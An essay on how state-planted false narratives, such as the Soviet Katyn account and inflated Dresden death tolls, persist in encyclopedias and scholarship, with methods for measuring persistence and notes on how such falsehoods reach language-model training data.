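# How long planted narratives persist in reference sources, and what that means for future training data

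## What planted narratives are and how their persistence is measured

A planted narrative is a false or forged account that a state, or people working for it, deliberately put into circulation. Many governments have produced them. Britain's MI6 sabotaged boats carrying Jewish refugees to Palestine and forged documents that blamed an invented Arab group. The CIA planted articles and cartoons in Iranian newspapers as part of the 1953 coup effort. The Soviet KGB worked on a larger scale than either, and its many false stories included the claim that the US government had created the AIDS virus. *What's Old Is New Again*, a study of Cold War disinformation that covers all these operations, puts the KGB's foreign intelligence branch at about 15,000 officers in the 1980s. From 1982, all of them were required to take part in such work.

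Some planted narratives reached reference sources (encyclopedias, textbooks and standard scholarly books). They can now spread from there into language models, the systems behind chatbots, because developers train these models on web text that includes Wikipedia. How long a planted account survives once good evidence against it is public therefore matters for training data as well as for history.

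### What counts as planted

Laszlo Szabo, a Hungarian intelligence officer who defected, told the US Congress how stories were planted. His chief had told him in 1965 that a good idea needed no basis in fact. Headquarters would make it look truthful and place it "in some little paper somewhere", and Hungarian officers would then get it republished everywhere. Ladislav Bittman, another Soviet-bloc defector, preferred to start from real grievances because he thought people were unlikely to believe a complete fabrication. A planted narrative can therefore be largely true, but it is defined by its false core and the intent behind it.

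An honest error differs from a planted narrative in intent. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, distinguish people who pass on a falsehood they believe from people who invent one to deceive. An editor who copies a planted story into an encyclopedia in good faith makes an honest error, but the story is still planted, because the term describes where a claim came from.

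A private hoax is intended to deceive but has no state behind it. *Disinformation and Scholarly Communications* (White, 2022) recounts the best-known academic case. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal got a parody full of deliberate nonsense published in the journal *Social Text*, then revealed the hoax a few months later. Sokal wanted readers to find out, so he supplied the exposure date himself, which states rarely do.

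Planted narratives are harder to distinguish from open propaganda, which aims to persuade, often under the state's own name, and may be accurate. *What's Old Is New Again* requires disinformation to be unattributable to a government. That would exclude the Soviet account of the Katyn massacre, which was an official position from the start. The account still belongs among planted narratives because the state presented as established fact something it knew to be false.

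The more familiar word "misinformation" is little help here because sources define it differently. *What's Old Is New Again* uses it for falsehoods that a government issues openly. Wardle and Derakhshan (2017), in *Information disorder*, a report for the Council of Europe, use it for false news that people share without meaning harm, and White uses it for misleading information regardless of intent. Wardle and Derakhshan also have a category for genuine information that someone spreads to cause harm. An authentic document leaked for that purpose belongs in this category and is not a plant.

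*When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes articles that omit a false claim, adopt it, quote it in order to reject it, or report it as one side of an unresolved dispute. Only adoption is contamination, meaning the presence of a planted narrative, stated as fact, in a reference source or training set. An unresolved mention that remains after the main sources are corrected is residue. Searching for a claim's wording and counting endorsements of it can show opposite trends. Liu had language models write articles over several rounds, giving some models earlier generated articles and others outside material. The share of articles containing the complete false claim was 7.29 percentage points higher with the generated articles than with outside material, but the share endorsing it was 8.33 points lower.

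### How web text becomes a language model

Training data usually starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it finds. Developers often use Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages. They then filter the pages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of this process for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The first filters, which removed spam, repetitive pages and text in languages other than English, cut the web pool by 84.6% and left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates reduced that to 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored the remaining pages for quality, and the team dropped low-scoring pages and sampled the best ones up to seven times.

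Quality here means resemblance to a set of good examples, mostly questions with helpful answers, so a fluent, well-organised falsehood can score well. The Olmo team based its choice of examples partly on an earlier dataset called DCLM, and *CORTEX* (2026), in a comparison of pipelines, marks DCLM as having no check for factual accuracy.

Pretraining comes next. The model repeatedly predicts text from this collection, and each error leads to small adjustments in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. The weights hold whatever the model has learned about the world, but not as a list of claims from which an editor could delete one. Later training, called post-training, uses much smaller sets of examples and rewards to shape how the model answers.

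A chatbot may also fetch web pages when it answers, which is called retrieval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats web access as part of the system that developers build around a model, and notes that access to databases of recent facts can keep a system current without repeating pretraining. A chatbot can therefore have an old falsehood in its weights but retrieve a correct page, or the reverse.

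Each source of training data has its own cut-off date. Olmo 3 came out in late 2025 but used a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, so an article that editors corrected in the summer of 2023 was still uncorrected in its training data. Web text can be more recent. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (April 2026) reports using Common Crawl pages up to October 2025.

### Five dates

A usable record of a planted narrative needs five dates:

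- **Planting:** the state first puts the account into circulation.
- **Entry:** a particular reference source first states it as fact.
- **Exposure:** evidence sufficient to refute it becomes public.
- **Correction:** that source stops stating it as fact.
- **Last known repetition:** the latest statement of it as fact, anywhere, that researchers have found.

In a hypothetical case, a state plants a forged letter in 1962, an encyclopedia accepts it in 1969, historians expose it in 1984, the editors correct the entry in 1994, and a textbook repeats the story in 2021. The table shows the number of years between each pair of dates.

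| From | To entry (1969) | To exposure (1984) | To correction (1994) | To last repetition (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planting (1962) | 7 | 22 | 32 | 59 |
| Entry (1969) | | 15 | 25 | 52 |
| Exposure (1984) | | | 10 | 37 |
| Correction (1994) | | | | 27 |

There are ten ways to measure how long the falsehood lasted in this case, and each gives a different answer. Readers of the encyclopedia encountered it for 25 years. The correction lag, from exposure to correction, was 10 years. This is the fairest test of the editors because they could hardly have acted before anyone published the evidence. Another measure gives 59 years, the figure someone would choose to argue that falsehoods never disappear.

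A planted story can enter an encyclopedia after it has been exposed. Retracted scientific papers present a similar problem. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that editors added 20.1% of the citations to such papers after the retraction, with no warning in the text. The study therefore measured persistence from the retraction or the citation, whichever came later. The same rule suits planted stories added after their exposure.

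They counted a citation as corrected if it was removed or if the article's text carried a visible warning, and ignored notes that appear only in the reference list. RetractionBot, an automated program, flagged 59% of the problem citations at some point. If its flags had counted, the reported median persistence of 3.68 years would probably have been shorter.

The last known repetition is the least reliable of the five dates because it is only a lower bound, and a more thorough search may find a later one. A period without repetitions is also poor evidence that a narrative has ended. *Measuring Time-Horizon Engagement Effectiveness* (2026) profiles ten hoax, conspiracy and folklore topics and classes eight as intermittent. The moon-landing hoax, for instance, had six reactivations across 17.7 years.

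### Entries that nobody has corrected yet

Suppose a researcher follows ten false encyclopedia entries from the date each was exposed until the study ends in 2020. Editors corrected six of them, after 1, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 12 years. The other four were still uncorrected when the study ended, 3, 6, 10 and 15 years after exposure.

The median for the six corrected entries is 5.5 years, which is too short because it leaves out the four entries not yet corrected. Treating those four as if editors had corrected them on the study's last day gives a median of 6.5 years, which is still too short because it counts "at least 15 years" as exactly 15 years.

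Statisticians call the four entries right-censored: the event, if it ever comes, lies beyond the end of observation. Medical researchers have the same trouble with patients who are still alive when a trial closes, and survival analysis exists to deal with it. The standard tool, which Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain for cancer studies, is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. At each correction, count the entries still under observation just beforehand (n) and the entries corrected at that point (d). Then multiply the previous surviving share by the fraction that came through:

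S(now) = S(before) × (1 − d/n)

| Years since exposure | Under observation (n) | Corrected (d) | Share still uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 0.21 |

The entry that researchers could follow for only three years counts in the first two rows, then drops out because nothing is known about it after that. The surviving share first falls below one half at nine years, which is the estimated median and well above both naive figures. The last row is based on only two entries, so it is not very reliable, which is typical of the tail of such curves.

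The method requires censored entries to be as likely to be corrected later as those still under observation. This is usually true when entries are censored because the study ends on a fixed date, but may not be when an encyclopedia goes out of print. If neglected works are both more likely to go out of print and slower to be corrected, losing them makes the estimated persistence too short. When a story appears in one printed edition but not the next, the correction can be dated only to the period between them, so using the later edition's date overstates the lag.

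### Half-lives

For a quantity such as the share of people who believe a story, a half-life is often handier. If the quantity falls from N₀ to Nₜ over a time t, and decays exponentially, then

t½ = t · ln 2 / ln(N₀/Nₜ)

Exponential decay means the same proportion disappears each year. If belief decays this way and drops from 40% to 25% in ten years, its half-life is 10 × 0.693 / 0.470, or about 14.7 years. When corrections to entries follow exponential decay, the rate of correction among entries still uncorrected (the hazard, in survival analysis) stays constant.

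A single half-life often describes persistence poorly, because editors catch the easy cases first and the rate of removal then falls. Kumar and colleagues found that Wikipedia's editors flagged 92% of the hoaxes they ever caught within a day of the routine check on new articles. That gives a half-life of under seven hours, and at that rate only about one hoax in 50 million would last a week. About 6% did. The formula also fails for hoaxes that survived the first day. They had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month, which suggests a half-life of a month and a chance of about 0.02% of lasting another year, but the observed figure was 18%.

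Surveys of belief can also mislead if a core of believers never changes its mind, because the calculated half-life then grows with each new survey. Small changes between surveys give unreliable estimates. A fall from 40% to 38% over ten years implies a half-life of 135 years, but if the second figure is off by three points, the true half-life could be 52 years, or there could have been no decline at all. When belief in a story revives, no half-life can be calculated for that period.

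### Which cases get counted

All of these methods work only on cases that somebody has found. Kumar and colleagues counted 21,218 hoax articles that editors had flagged and deleted, so the count excludes any hoax that nobody noticed. An undiscovered plant is missing from the study altogether, unlike a censored entry, which is included with an unfinished duration. Well-hidden plants are the most likely to be missing, so estimates of the time from planting to exposure are too short and counts of plants are too low. The bias is greatest for recent years. Any plant from 2020 that researchers know about in 2026 must have come to light within six years, so exposure would appear to be getting faster even if nothing had changed.

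Studies of famous planted narratives overstate both how long such narratives last and how far they spread. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (Elebiary and Ciampaglia, 2023) used Wikipedia's public list of hoaxes, which had 190 titles. The list includes only hoaxes that went undetected for more than a month or that reliable media discussed. Kumar and colleagues found that editors caught 96% of detected hoaxes within a month, so the list leaves out nearly all ordinary hoaxes, and an average lifetime calculated from it would be far too high. Cold War cases are probably skewed in the same way, because a forgery that a newspaper editor threw away in 1965 left historians little to write about.

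Uneven access to archives also biases the sample of known plants. Much of what outsiders know about KGB operations comes from defectors and stolen files, while Russia still keeps its records of them secret. The sample therefore over-represents services that had leaks. It is unclear whether this makes estimates of duration too long or too short.

These biases may not cancel, because they affect different intervals. Undiscovered plants distort estimates of the time from planting to exposure, while fame inflates the time after exposure. The correction lag starts at exposure, so only the second bias affects it, and a lag taken from famous cases is probably too long for planted narratives in general.

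## When the state controls the reference works: the Katyn massacre

In the spring of 1940 the Soviet secret police, the NKVD, shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners on the orders of Stalin's Politburo, the small committee that ran the Communist Party. The Red Army had captured most of them after it invaded eastern Poland the previous September. The massacre is named after Katyn Forest near Smolensk, one of the burial sites. The Soviet government blamed Germany for it from 1943 until 1990.

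Katyn is an unusually famous case of a planted narrative. The Soviet government planted the account and also ran the country's encyclopedias, censors and archives, so no editor there could correct the record without the state's permission.

### Building the Soviet account

The German army had held the Smolensk region since 1941. On 13 April 1943 Radio Berlin announced the discovery of Polish officers' bodies at Katyn, and Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, used the news to try to split the Allies. Moscow radio replied on 15 April that the Poles had been doing construction work west of Smolensk in 1941 and had fallen "into the hands of German fascist executioners" that summer (quoted in Wasilewski, *The Katyn Lie*, 2020). The statement gave no details of any shooting, and Wasilewski suspects this was because the Soviets did not yet know what evidence the Germans had. When the Polish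 government in exile asked the Red Cross to investigate, Moscow accused it of helping Goebbels and broke off relations on 25 April.

Wasilewski writes for Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, a state body, but the account of what happened next draws on files in Russian archives. On 22 September 1943, while the Red Army was still 30 to 35 kilometres from Katyn, the Communist Party's propaganda chief asked for steps to "unmask the German provocation" and proposed a commission. Before the commission went in, a secret police team under Vsevolod Merkulov and Sergei Kruglov carried out what its report called a "preliminary investigation", from 5 October 1943 to 10 January 1944. Merkulov was one of the three officials the Politburo had put in charge of the killings in 1940.

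The team's officers opened the graves and placed forged papers beside the bodies. They used papers dated between July 1940 and June 1941 to make it look as if the men had still been alive after the spring of 1940. One card, dated 20 June 1941, supposedly came from a Stanisław Kuczyński, who had not died at Katyn.

The officers also questioned 95 people. Anyone who had lived under German occupation could face a charge of collaboration, and the officers used that threat. They isolated witnesses who had already testified to the Germans until those witnesses changed their stories. Parfion Kiselov, whose 1943 testimony had pointed to Soviet guilt, withdrew it in front of foreign journalists in January 1944. The team's report concluded that German troops had shot the Poles in late August and September 1941 and later killed 500 Russian prisoners who had dug at the graves.

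The public inquiry began only then. On 12 January 1944 the government appointed a Special Commission, which historians usually call the Burdenko Commission after its chairman, the surgeon Nikolai Burdenko. Its official title already named "German fascist invaders" as the killers. Lavrentiy Beria, the NKVD chief who had proposed the shootings in 1940, was consulted on the commission's membership. Its members included the novelist Aleksey Tolstoy and a senior Orthodox bishop. At the first meeting Tolstoy remarked that the graves ought to contain papers from after 1940. Kruglov, whose officers had been planting such papers, agreed that anything later than spring 1940 would be material evidence.

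The commission heard only witnesses whom the police had already questioned, and it reached its verdict after about ten days. It held a press conference on 22 January, two days before signing its report. Richard Lauterbach of *Time* magazine asked whether the victims' sweaters and thermal underwear were too warm for August and September. One member answered that September nights were cold, and Tolstoy said the prisoners had no other clothes. The final report dropped August and put the killings in "autumn". Wasilewski thinks Lauterbach's question may have prompted the change.

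This report, by the Soviet Special Commission (1944), was the standard text of the Soviet account for more than four decades. It looked like a serious inquiry, with witnesses, exhumations and medical findings, which helped it win acceptance abroad. Fischer notes in *The Katyn Controversy*, a history published by the CIA, that three American journalists and Kathleen Harriman, the US ambassador's daughter, endorsed the findings after seeing the planted exhibits. Harriman later withdrew her endorsement before a US congressional committee.

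Soviet prosecutors then tried to have the Nuremberg tribunal convict Germans of the massacre, submitting the commission's report as exhibit USSR-54. They also used the name of a German unit and its commander that Merkulov and Kruglov had supplied, with consequences Wasilewski calls disastrous for the Soviet side. German and Soviet witnesses gave conflicting testimony in July 1946, and the tribunal convicted nobody of the massacre. According to the U.S. Department of State's *The Katyn Mass Graves* (1951), the evidence remained inconclusive and the Soviet side did not press its case.

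Soviet officials still cited the tribunal despite that failure. An article from the Hoover Institution quotes instructions the Soviet leadership sent to an ambassador in 1971, when it was trying to block a BBC film about Katyn. He was to tell the British that Nuremberg had found Germans guilty of shooting the Poles. This added a second false claim to the planted account, since the tribunal had declined to endorse the Soviet version of the massacre.

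### What the encyclopedias printed, and what they left out

The Great Soviet Encyclopedia was the country's main general reference work. The Katyn entry in its second edition (1950–1958) appeared in 1953. Wasilewski reports that the entry followed the Burdenko account in full and attacked American attempts to investigate.

Those attempts had just produced the first large public body of evidence from outside the wartime governments. As late as October 1951, State Department analysts were still presenting the German, Polish and Soviet accounts side by side and noting that no independent authority had ever examined the site. The US House Select Committee on the Katyn Forest Massacre (1952) went further. It heard 81 witnesses, examined 183 exhibits and took more than 100 depositions, as Fischer recounts, and issued its interim report on 2 July.

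July 1952 is therefore a reasonable exposure date for readers outside the Soviet bloc. The German findings of 1943 had pointed to the right culprit, but they came from Nazi propaganda, and readers had good reason to distrust them. If we use the 1952 date, the falsehood entered the encyclopedia a year after its exposure. The Soviet government already knew the truth, so the date applies only to outsiders.

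Wasilewski writes that encyclopedias in the Soviet Union and communist Poland generally ignored Katyn from the 1960s to the 1980s. Fischer adds that Soviet officials removed it from maps. In 1969 the Soviet authorities opened a national war memorial at Khatyn, a Belarusian village where German troops and local collaborators had killed 149 people. The Germans had destroyed thousands of villages, and both Fischer and the Hoover article connect the choice of Khatyn to the similarity of the names. According to the Hoover article, entries on Khatyn then displaced entries on Katyn in Polish encyclopedias and historical dictionaries.

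Omission should be treated as a separate form of contamination. By the usual test, a source has corrected itself once it stops stating the narrative as fact. An encyclopedia with no Katyn entry passes that test, although its readers learn nothing about who killed the Poles. A search for the false claim would also find nothing. The third edition of the Great Soviet Encyclopedia, published from 1969 to 1978, dates from this period of silence. Macmillan published it in English, and a replica of the Russian text went online in 2000, so its omissions remained in circulation after the Soviet Union collapsed.

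The state kept to its account even while it stayed silent. In 1959 the KGB chief, Alexander Shelepin, proposed destroying the files on all 21,857 victims. In a memo quoted in the Hoover article, he argued that the Burdenko findings had become "firmly established in the international public opinion" and that any leak could only do harm. A Polish censorship record of 1975 contains the instruction to officials that "no attempt should be made to make the USSR liable". The Polish army was still printing the Burdenko account in brochures for its own use in 1980 and 1981. Some Polish history books left out who had done the killing but condemned the wartime government in exile for siding with Goebbels. A reader could infer German guilt from such a passage, although it did not state that falsehood directly.

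### The Beria pages

A Soviet encyclopedia could change quickly when the party wanted it to. The best-known example concerns Beria himself. The fifth volume of the second edition went to press in September 1950 with an admiring biography and a portrait of him. He fell from power in mid-1953 and was dead by the end of the year. The publisher then sent subscribers a note, which Time magazine quoted at the time. It recommended that they cut out pages 21 to 24 and the portrait "with scissors or a razor blade" and insert the enclosed replacements, which included pictures of the Bering Sea.

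The story is sound, though retellings vary. Abraham Brumberg, who edited a US government journal on communism, dates the note to early 1954 but gives the volume as II. The Los Angeles Times' *When Facts Become Fiction* (1991) describes the recommendation as an order. A full translation of the note in iBookBinding's *Soviet Censorship Bookbinding Tutorial* includes advice to leave a margin of the old page so the new one could be pasted to it.

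The publisher replaced the Beria entry within about half a year. The Katyn entry appeared in the same edition in 1953, yet the government kept to its account of the massacre for another 37 years. Printing schedules cannot explain the difference; the Katyn account went uncorrected for as long as the leadership wanted it to stand.

The method relied on subscribers to do the cutting, and some never did. Collectors now look for copies with the Beria entry intact. Brumberg describes an alteration that was harder to spot, in the ninth volume of the Small Soviet Encyclopedia of 1941. Franklin Roosevelt is a "spokesman of the American bourgeoisie" in some copies and "an outstanding American statesman" in others. The volume had gone to press in March, and Brumberg infers that the binders were still working through the 90,000 copies when Germany invaded in June and Roosevelt became an ally. Copies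 of a Soviet encyclopedia with the same title, volume and year can therefore differ, and a historian may need to compare them.

The end of party control did not immediately produce better entries. In November 1991 Andrei Zaitsev, who ran the history department at the encyclopedia's publisher, told the Los Angeles Times, "We want to tell the truth, but we don't know where it lies anymore." He sometimes could not find historians able to write the new articles.

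Western reference works now hold the Soviets responsible for the massacre. The Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia (2024) says the Soviet commission of 1944 "alleged" German guilt, then lists the congressional inquiry and the later Soviet and Russian disclosures. An entry titled *Katyn* on Encyclopedia.com attributes the executions to the NKVD in its first sentence. Both texts reflect the disclosures of the 1990s, so they don't show how Western editors worded their entries before then. The earlier wording is worth checking because Washington and London officially accepted the Soviet version for the rest of the war.

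### How the admission came out

| Date | What became public | Years after the radio statement of April 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| July 1952 | Interim report of the US House committee | 9 |
| April 1990 | Soviet admission that the NKVD did the killing | 47 |
| October 1992 | The Politburo's order of 5 March 1940 | 49 |
| November 2010 | Declaration by the Duma, Russia's lower house, that Stalin gave the order | 67 |

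The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev set up a joint commission of Soviet and Polish historians in 1987, but its Soviet members had no authority to question the official version. Grigoryan's study of how Soviet and Russian writers treated the start of the war notes that the statement the commission published in *Pravda* in May 1989 did not mention Katyn. By then Gorbachev's advisers were recommending an admission, arguing in a March 1989 memo that it "would cause less damage than the current course of doing nothing".

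The admission of 13 April 1990 was incomplete. Gorbachev gave Poland documents showing that the NKVD was responsible, but blamed Beria and Merkulov and said that no order from above had turned up. Fischer thinks Gorbachev had almost certainly read the order by 1989. In October 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, gave Poland a copy of the order, explaining that it had only recently come to light, but the Politburo's file on Katyn records which Soviet leaders had taken the file out, from Nikita Khrushchev to Gorbachev.

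These evasions damaged the correction. People who still denied Soviet guilt could point out that Gorbachev had said there was no order and that Yeltsin had then found one, and they concluded that it was forged. In a 2005 ruling, Russia's chief military prosecutor accepted that the NKVD had condemned 14,542 Polish prisoners to death, but confirmed only 1,803 deaths. According to the Hoover article, this left room for deniers to claim that the others had survived until the Germans came.

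The Duma's declaration was much clearer. It said the killings took place on the "direct orders of Stalin and other Soviet officials", and it passed with the support of 342 of the 450 members, according to The Moscow Times' *Duma Votes to Blame Stalin for Katyn Massacre* (2010). The Communist Party opposed it.

### What Russians knew in 2010

The Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, asked people about Katyn on 16–19 April 2010, twenty years after the admission. Katyn was in the news because a plane carrying the Polish president to a memorial ceremony there had crashed on 10 April. Alexei Levinson, a sociologist at the center, described the results in openDemocracy's *After the plane crash*.

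| | All adults | Under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Had never heard of Katyn | about 25% | 37% |
| Had no view on who did the killing | 47% | 56% |
| Did not know that Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, had accepted Russian responsibility | 65% | 83% |

Only 24% of adults knew that the Soviet leadership had admitted responsibility in 1990. Among people under 25, 23% blamed Hitler's government for the killings and 21% blamed Stalin's. These must be shares of the whole age group, because they add up to 100% with the 56% who had no opinion, although Levinson describes them as shares of the young people who had one.

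The two-point lead for the false answer means little. Levinson gives no sample size, but in a group of 250 people, each figure would have a margin of error of about five points. It is safer to say that young Russians who had a view were evenly divided. In the other age groups, people with a view blamed Stalin by about two to one.

That difference is surprising if Soviet schooling was what sustained the lie. People under 25 in 2010 were born after the spring of 1985, so nearly all of their schooling came after the 1990 admission. Their elders had grown up with the Soviet account or with silence, but many had also been adults when newspapers reported the truth. A plausible explanation is that people learned of the admission mainly from the news and later teaching did little to pass it on, though Levinson leaves the cause open. Among the young, 22% knew of documents proving NKVD guilt but still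 had doubts, while 13% knew of them and had none.

More people were uninformed than believed the Soviet account. Surveying people only on whether Germany was guilty would therefore have underestimated the cover-up's lasting effect.

### Taking back a correction

The Soviet government had a precedent for dropping an official admission without retracting it. The party denounced Stalin's mass purges in 1956. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stalin's purges omitted in new Soviet encyclopedia* (1982) reported that a new edition of the official encyclopedia, prepared for publication that year, left them out.

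The Russian retreat over Katyn has been more gradual. Newspaper articles blaming the Nazis began to appear again in late 2007 and early 2008, though the Hoover article found no evidence that the Kremlin was behind them. According to RFE/RL's *After 80 Years, The 'Katyn Lie' Lives On In Russia*, the official position in March 2020 was still that of the 2010 declaration. Denials came from social media and from politicians such as the Communist deputy Leonid Kalashnikov, who reportedly called Beria's letter proposing the executions an "obvious fake". Some posts falsely claimed that the European Court of Human Rights had ruled that the documents released by Gorbachev and Yeltsin were forged. The court had actually ruled on Russia's refusal to hand over files from its investigation.

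Others accepted that Stalin gave the order but said Russia owed Poland no apology, because Soviet prisoners had died in Polish camps after the war of 1919–1920. Gorbachev had ordered a search for evidence of Polish crimes against the Soviet side soon after the 1990 admission. The camps argument is harder to correct than the forged story because the deaths were real. Releasing more documents about Katyn would not answer it, since the people who make it already accept who did the killing.

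In November 2023 Nikolai Ivanov, a Communist deputy, complained that a new history textbook said the NKVD had shot the Poles, a claim he said Goebbels had invented. Ivanov wanted the book to blame the Germans and to say that Nuremberg had established their guilt. The Soviet leadership had given its ambassador the same false claim about Nuremberg in 1971. The Duma's speaker responded to Ivanov by setting up a working group under a deputy speaker, Pyotr Tolstoy, to consider revising the official assessment, according to Charter 97's *Russia To Review Assessment Of NKVD Crimes In Katyn*, which cites the Russian news agency Interfax.

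Creating a working group did not reverse the correction, and the textbook passage that prompted the group was accurate. But the episode shows that the correction is vulnerable inside Russia, where the parliament that declared Stalin guilty can reopen the question and a ministry can rewrite a schoolbook. Neither can take back the evidence already abroad. Poland has copies of the execution order and the other documents Yeltsin released, and the Hoover Institution in California has Beria's proposal on microfilm. Russia has more control over the evidence it kept. In 2005 its prosecutors agreed to release 67 of their 183 volumes of evidence and kept the other 116 secret.

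## How false claims travel through scholarly citations: Dresden and Korea

British and American bombers attacked Dresden four times between 13 and 15 February 1945 and killed up to 25,000 people. Writers have since put the death toll as high as 500,000. The Soviet government could keep its Katyn account in print because it ran the country's reference works. Nobody had that control over Western books about Dresden, but inflated death tolls stayed in them for decades, largely because authors copied the figures from one another.

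Five figures matter most, and they have different origins.

| Number of dead | Where it came from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 18,375 counted, about 25,000 expected | Dresden police report, 15 March 1945 | Official count, since confirmed |
| "Closer to 200,000 than 100,000" | Swedish press, then the German Foreign Office, February–March 1945 | Spread by the German state |
| 202,040 counted, 250,000 expected | Forged version of a police order, TB 47 | Real figures with a zero added |
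| 35,000 | Dresden city administration, late 1946 | Official estimate, about 10,000 too high |
| 135,000 | Hans Voigt, a former official, in David Irving's book of 1963 | One man's unsupported estimate |

### The German campaign of 1945

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported on 25 February 1945, without offering evidence, that the number of dead in Dresden was closer to 200,000 than 100,000. DW's *Fact check* (2025) suggests that the few Swedish correspondents left in Berlin had taken the figure from Nazi press conferences. In early March the German Foreign Office told its legation in neutral Switzerland to use the same wording, and German newspapers quoted the foreign reports as confirmation. The figure then appeared to come from independent journalism, much as happens with circular sourcing on Wikipedia.

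The telegram to Switzerland is the best evidence that a state planted a false figure. The 2010 final report of the city-appointed commission of historians, *Abschlussbericht der Historikerkommission zu den Luftangriffen auf Dresden* (Neutzner, Schönherr and colleagues), dates the telegram to 7 March (DW gives 8 March). The police sent their report to Berlin about a week later, so the Foreign Office may not have had a full count. But it chose a figure for its effect abroad, and the commission found no document that supports one of that size.

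Some of the high figures came from local rumour rather than from Berlin. In letters that spring, people put the dead at anything from 20,000 to 260,000. One eyewitness gave the official figure as 20,000 and added that people were talking of 100,000 to 200,000 or more. Anyone who had seen the burnt-out centre had reason to expect an enormous toll. Because the rumours and the propaganda soon agreed, it is hard to say which of them a later claim came from.

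After the war the figures appeared in publications with no Nazi connection. Overy's chapter *The Post-War Debate* reports that a British campaign group, the Bombing Restriction Committee, claimed 200,000 to 300,000 dead in December 1945. A US congressman used 250,000 in 1953. A Red Cross relief commission printed 275,000 in 1948, explaining that its staff in Geneva had compiled the figure from travellers, eyewitnesses, newspapers and aid organisations. In 2008 the NPD, a German far-right party, cited the Red Cross report as proof but, as Neutzner and colleagues point out, ignored the report's description of its sources.

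The forged order's precision makes it more persuasive. Tagesbefehl 47 (Order of the Day No. 47, or TB 47) is dated 22 March 1945. Holocaust Denial on Trial's *Allied Air Raid on Dresden* compares the two versions. The authentic order gives 20,204 dead, an expected total of 25,000, and 6,865 bodies burned in the Altmarkt, a central square. The forgery gives 202,040, 250,000 and 68,650.

The forger's identity is less certain than the method. The Wilson Quarterly's *Sifting Dresden's Ashes* blames the German propaganda ministry, while Holocaust Denial on Trial says only that someone there was possibly responsible. The ministry is the obvious suspect because it was giving foreign journalists a figure of about a quarter of a million at the time. But this evidence is circumstantial and supports only the description "probably state-planted".

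### Where 135,000 came from

David Irving, a British writer later notorious as a Holocaust denier, published *The Destruction of Dresden* in 1963. It was the first English-language book devoted to the raids and attracted attention around the world. Its death toll of 135,000 rested solely on Hans Voigt, who had collected records of the dead for a missing-persons bureau in Dresden in 1945.

Irving's sources became public because he sued the American historian Deborah Lipstadt, who had called him a Holocaust denier, and her publisher, Penguin, for libel. He lost in 2000. The judgment, which Holocaust Denial on Trial has put online, goes through his evidence on Dresden in detail. Voigt's office had apparently identified some 40,000 of the dead, and Irving treated that as a minimum. Voigt also told him that the Russians got their figure of 35,000 by striking the first digit off 135,000.

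Nobody has corroborated that story. The death register survives in Dresden. Officials recorded the victims on numbered cards, and the highest number on a card for an unidentified body is 31,102. Separate books that listed the dead by street and house agree with the register. According to Overy, Voigt himself had reported only 35,000 dead in 1945 and apparently told Irving that the final tally could have been 100,000 higher.

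So the figure of 135,000 came from neither the Foreign Office telegram nor TB 47. Voigt may well have believed it. Wartime propaganda might have made such a number seem reasonable to him, but there is no evidence of that. The figure is best treated as an unsupported estimate.

The case against Voigt's number is that the cards contradict it, and his politics don't settle the matter. Irving complained that Richard Evans, the main expert witness against him, had dismissed Voigt as a "virulent fascist". In *David Irving*, Kamm checked the passage and found that Evans was quoting Dresden's communist mayor, and had warned that communists used such language about people who were a nuisance to them.

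Irving still defends the figure. In a letter to Times Higher Education, he argued that Voigt had been better placed than later historians to know the total. He also cited a decoded message of March 1945 in which the mayor listed 80,000 to 100,000 people as missing, which Irving says meant dead and unidentifiable. That reading is hard to accept. According to a police document that Neutzner and colleagues quote, 65–70% of the people on the register of missing and evacuated persons were living in Dresden again by December 1946, and another 5–10% had registered elsewhere.

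### How TB 47 got into the book

Irving's first edition called TB 47 "spurious", although he had not yet seen a copy. He changed his mind in November 1964 at the home of a Dresden photographer, Walter Hahn. Hahn had made his copy from one belonging to a doctor named Funfack, and Hahn's wife typed out another for Irving. The city archivist, who was also there, told Irving the document was an obvious forgery.

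Within about two weeks, Irving had described the contents to his German publisher as "sensational" and sent the text to the Provost of Coventry Cathedral for an exhibition, saying he had no doubt it was authentic. He named Funfack as the deputy chief medical officer responsible for disposing of the victims' bodies. In January 1965 Funfack wrote to him that he had never held that post and knew the numbers only third hand. The next month Theo Miller, who had kept the record of recovered bodies in 1945, wrote that he had recorded about 30,000 and that the total could not exceed 36,000. Irving never mentioned Miller in print. At the trial he said Miller might have been fantasising, an explanation the judge called absurd.

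TB 47 should have raised doubts. Evans pointed out that comparable raids on other German cities had killed between 1% and 3.3% of the population, while 250,000 dead would have been 20–30% of Dresden's. Even so, the 1966 paperback reproduced the document in an appendix without reservation. That edition now contained two unrelated figures, Voigt's 135,000 and the forger's 202,040, and each seemed to make the other more plausible.

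### From Irving to Blix, and onwards

Hans Blix, a Swedish lawyer who later led United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq, wrote an article on the law of bombardment for the *British Yearbook of International Law*. Overy dates it to 1978 in one place and 1977 in another. Blix wrote that the Dresden raid had killed 135,000 people, more than the atomic attacks on Japan. He took the number from Irving's 1963 book, and Irving had been given it by Voigt. A reader of the yearbook would see the number in a respected lawyer's article in a respected journal, and would have to trace it through Irving to Voigt to learn that the evidence was one man's recollection.

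Blix argued that bombing city centres was unlawful terror, and that argument can also be made about a raid that kills 25,000 civilians. The comparison with Hiroshima depended on the higher death toll, and it was this comparison that other writers repeated. In 1986, Wilhelm Berthold used the figure of 135,000 to call Dresden the most murderous operation of the war, "Hiroshima included".

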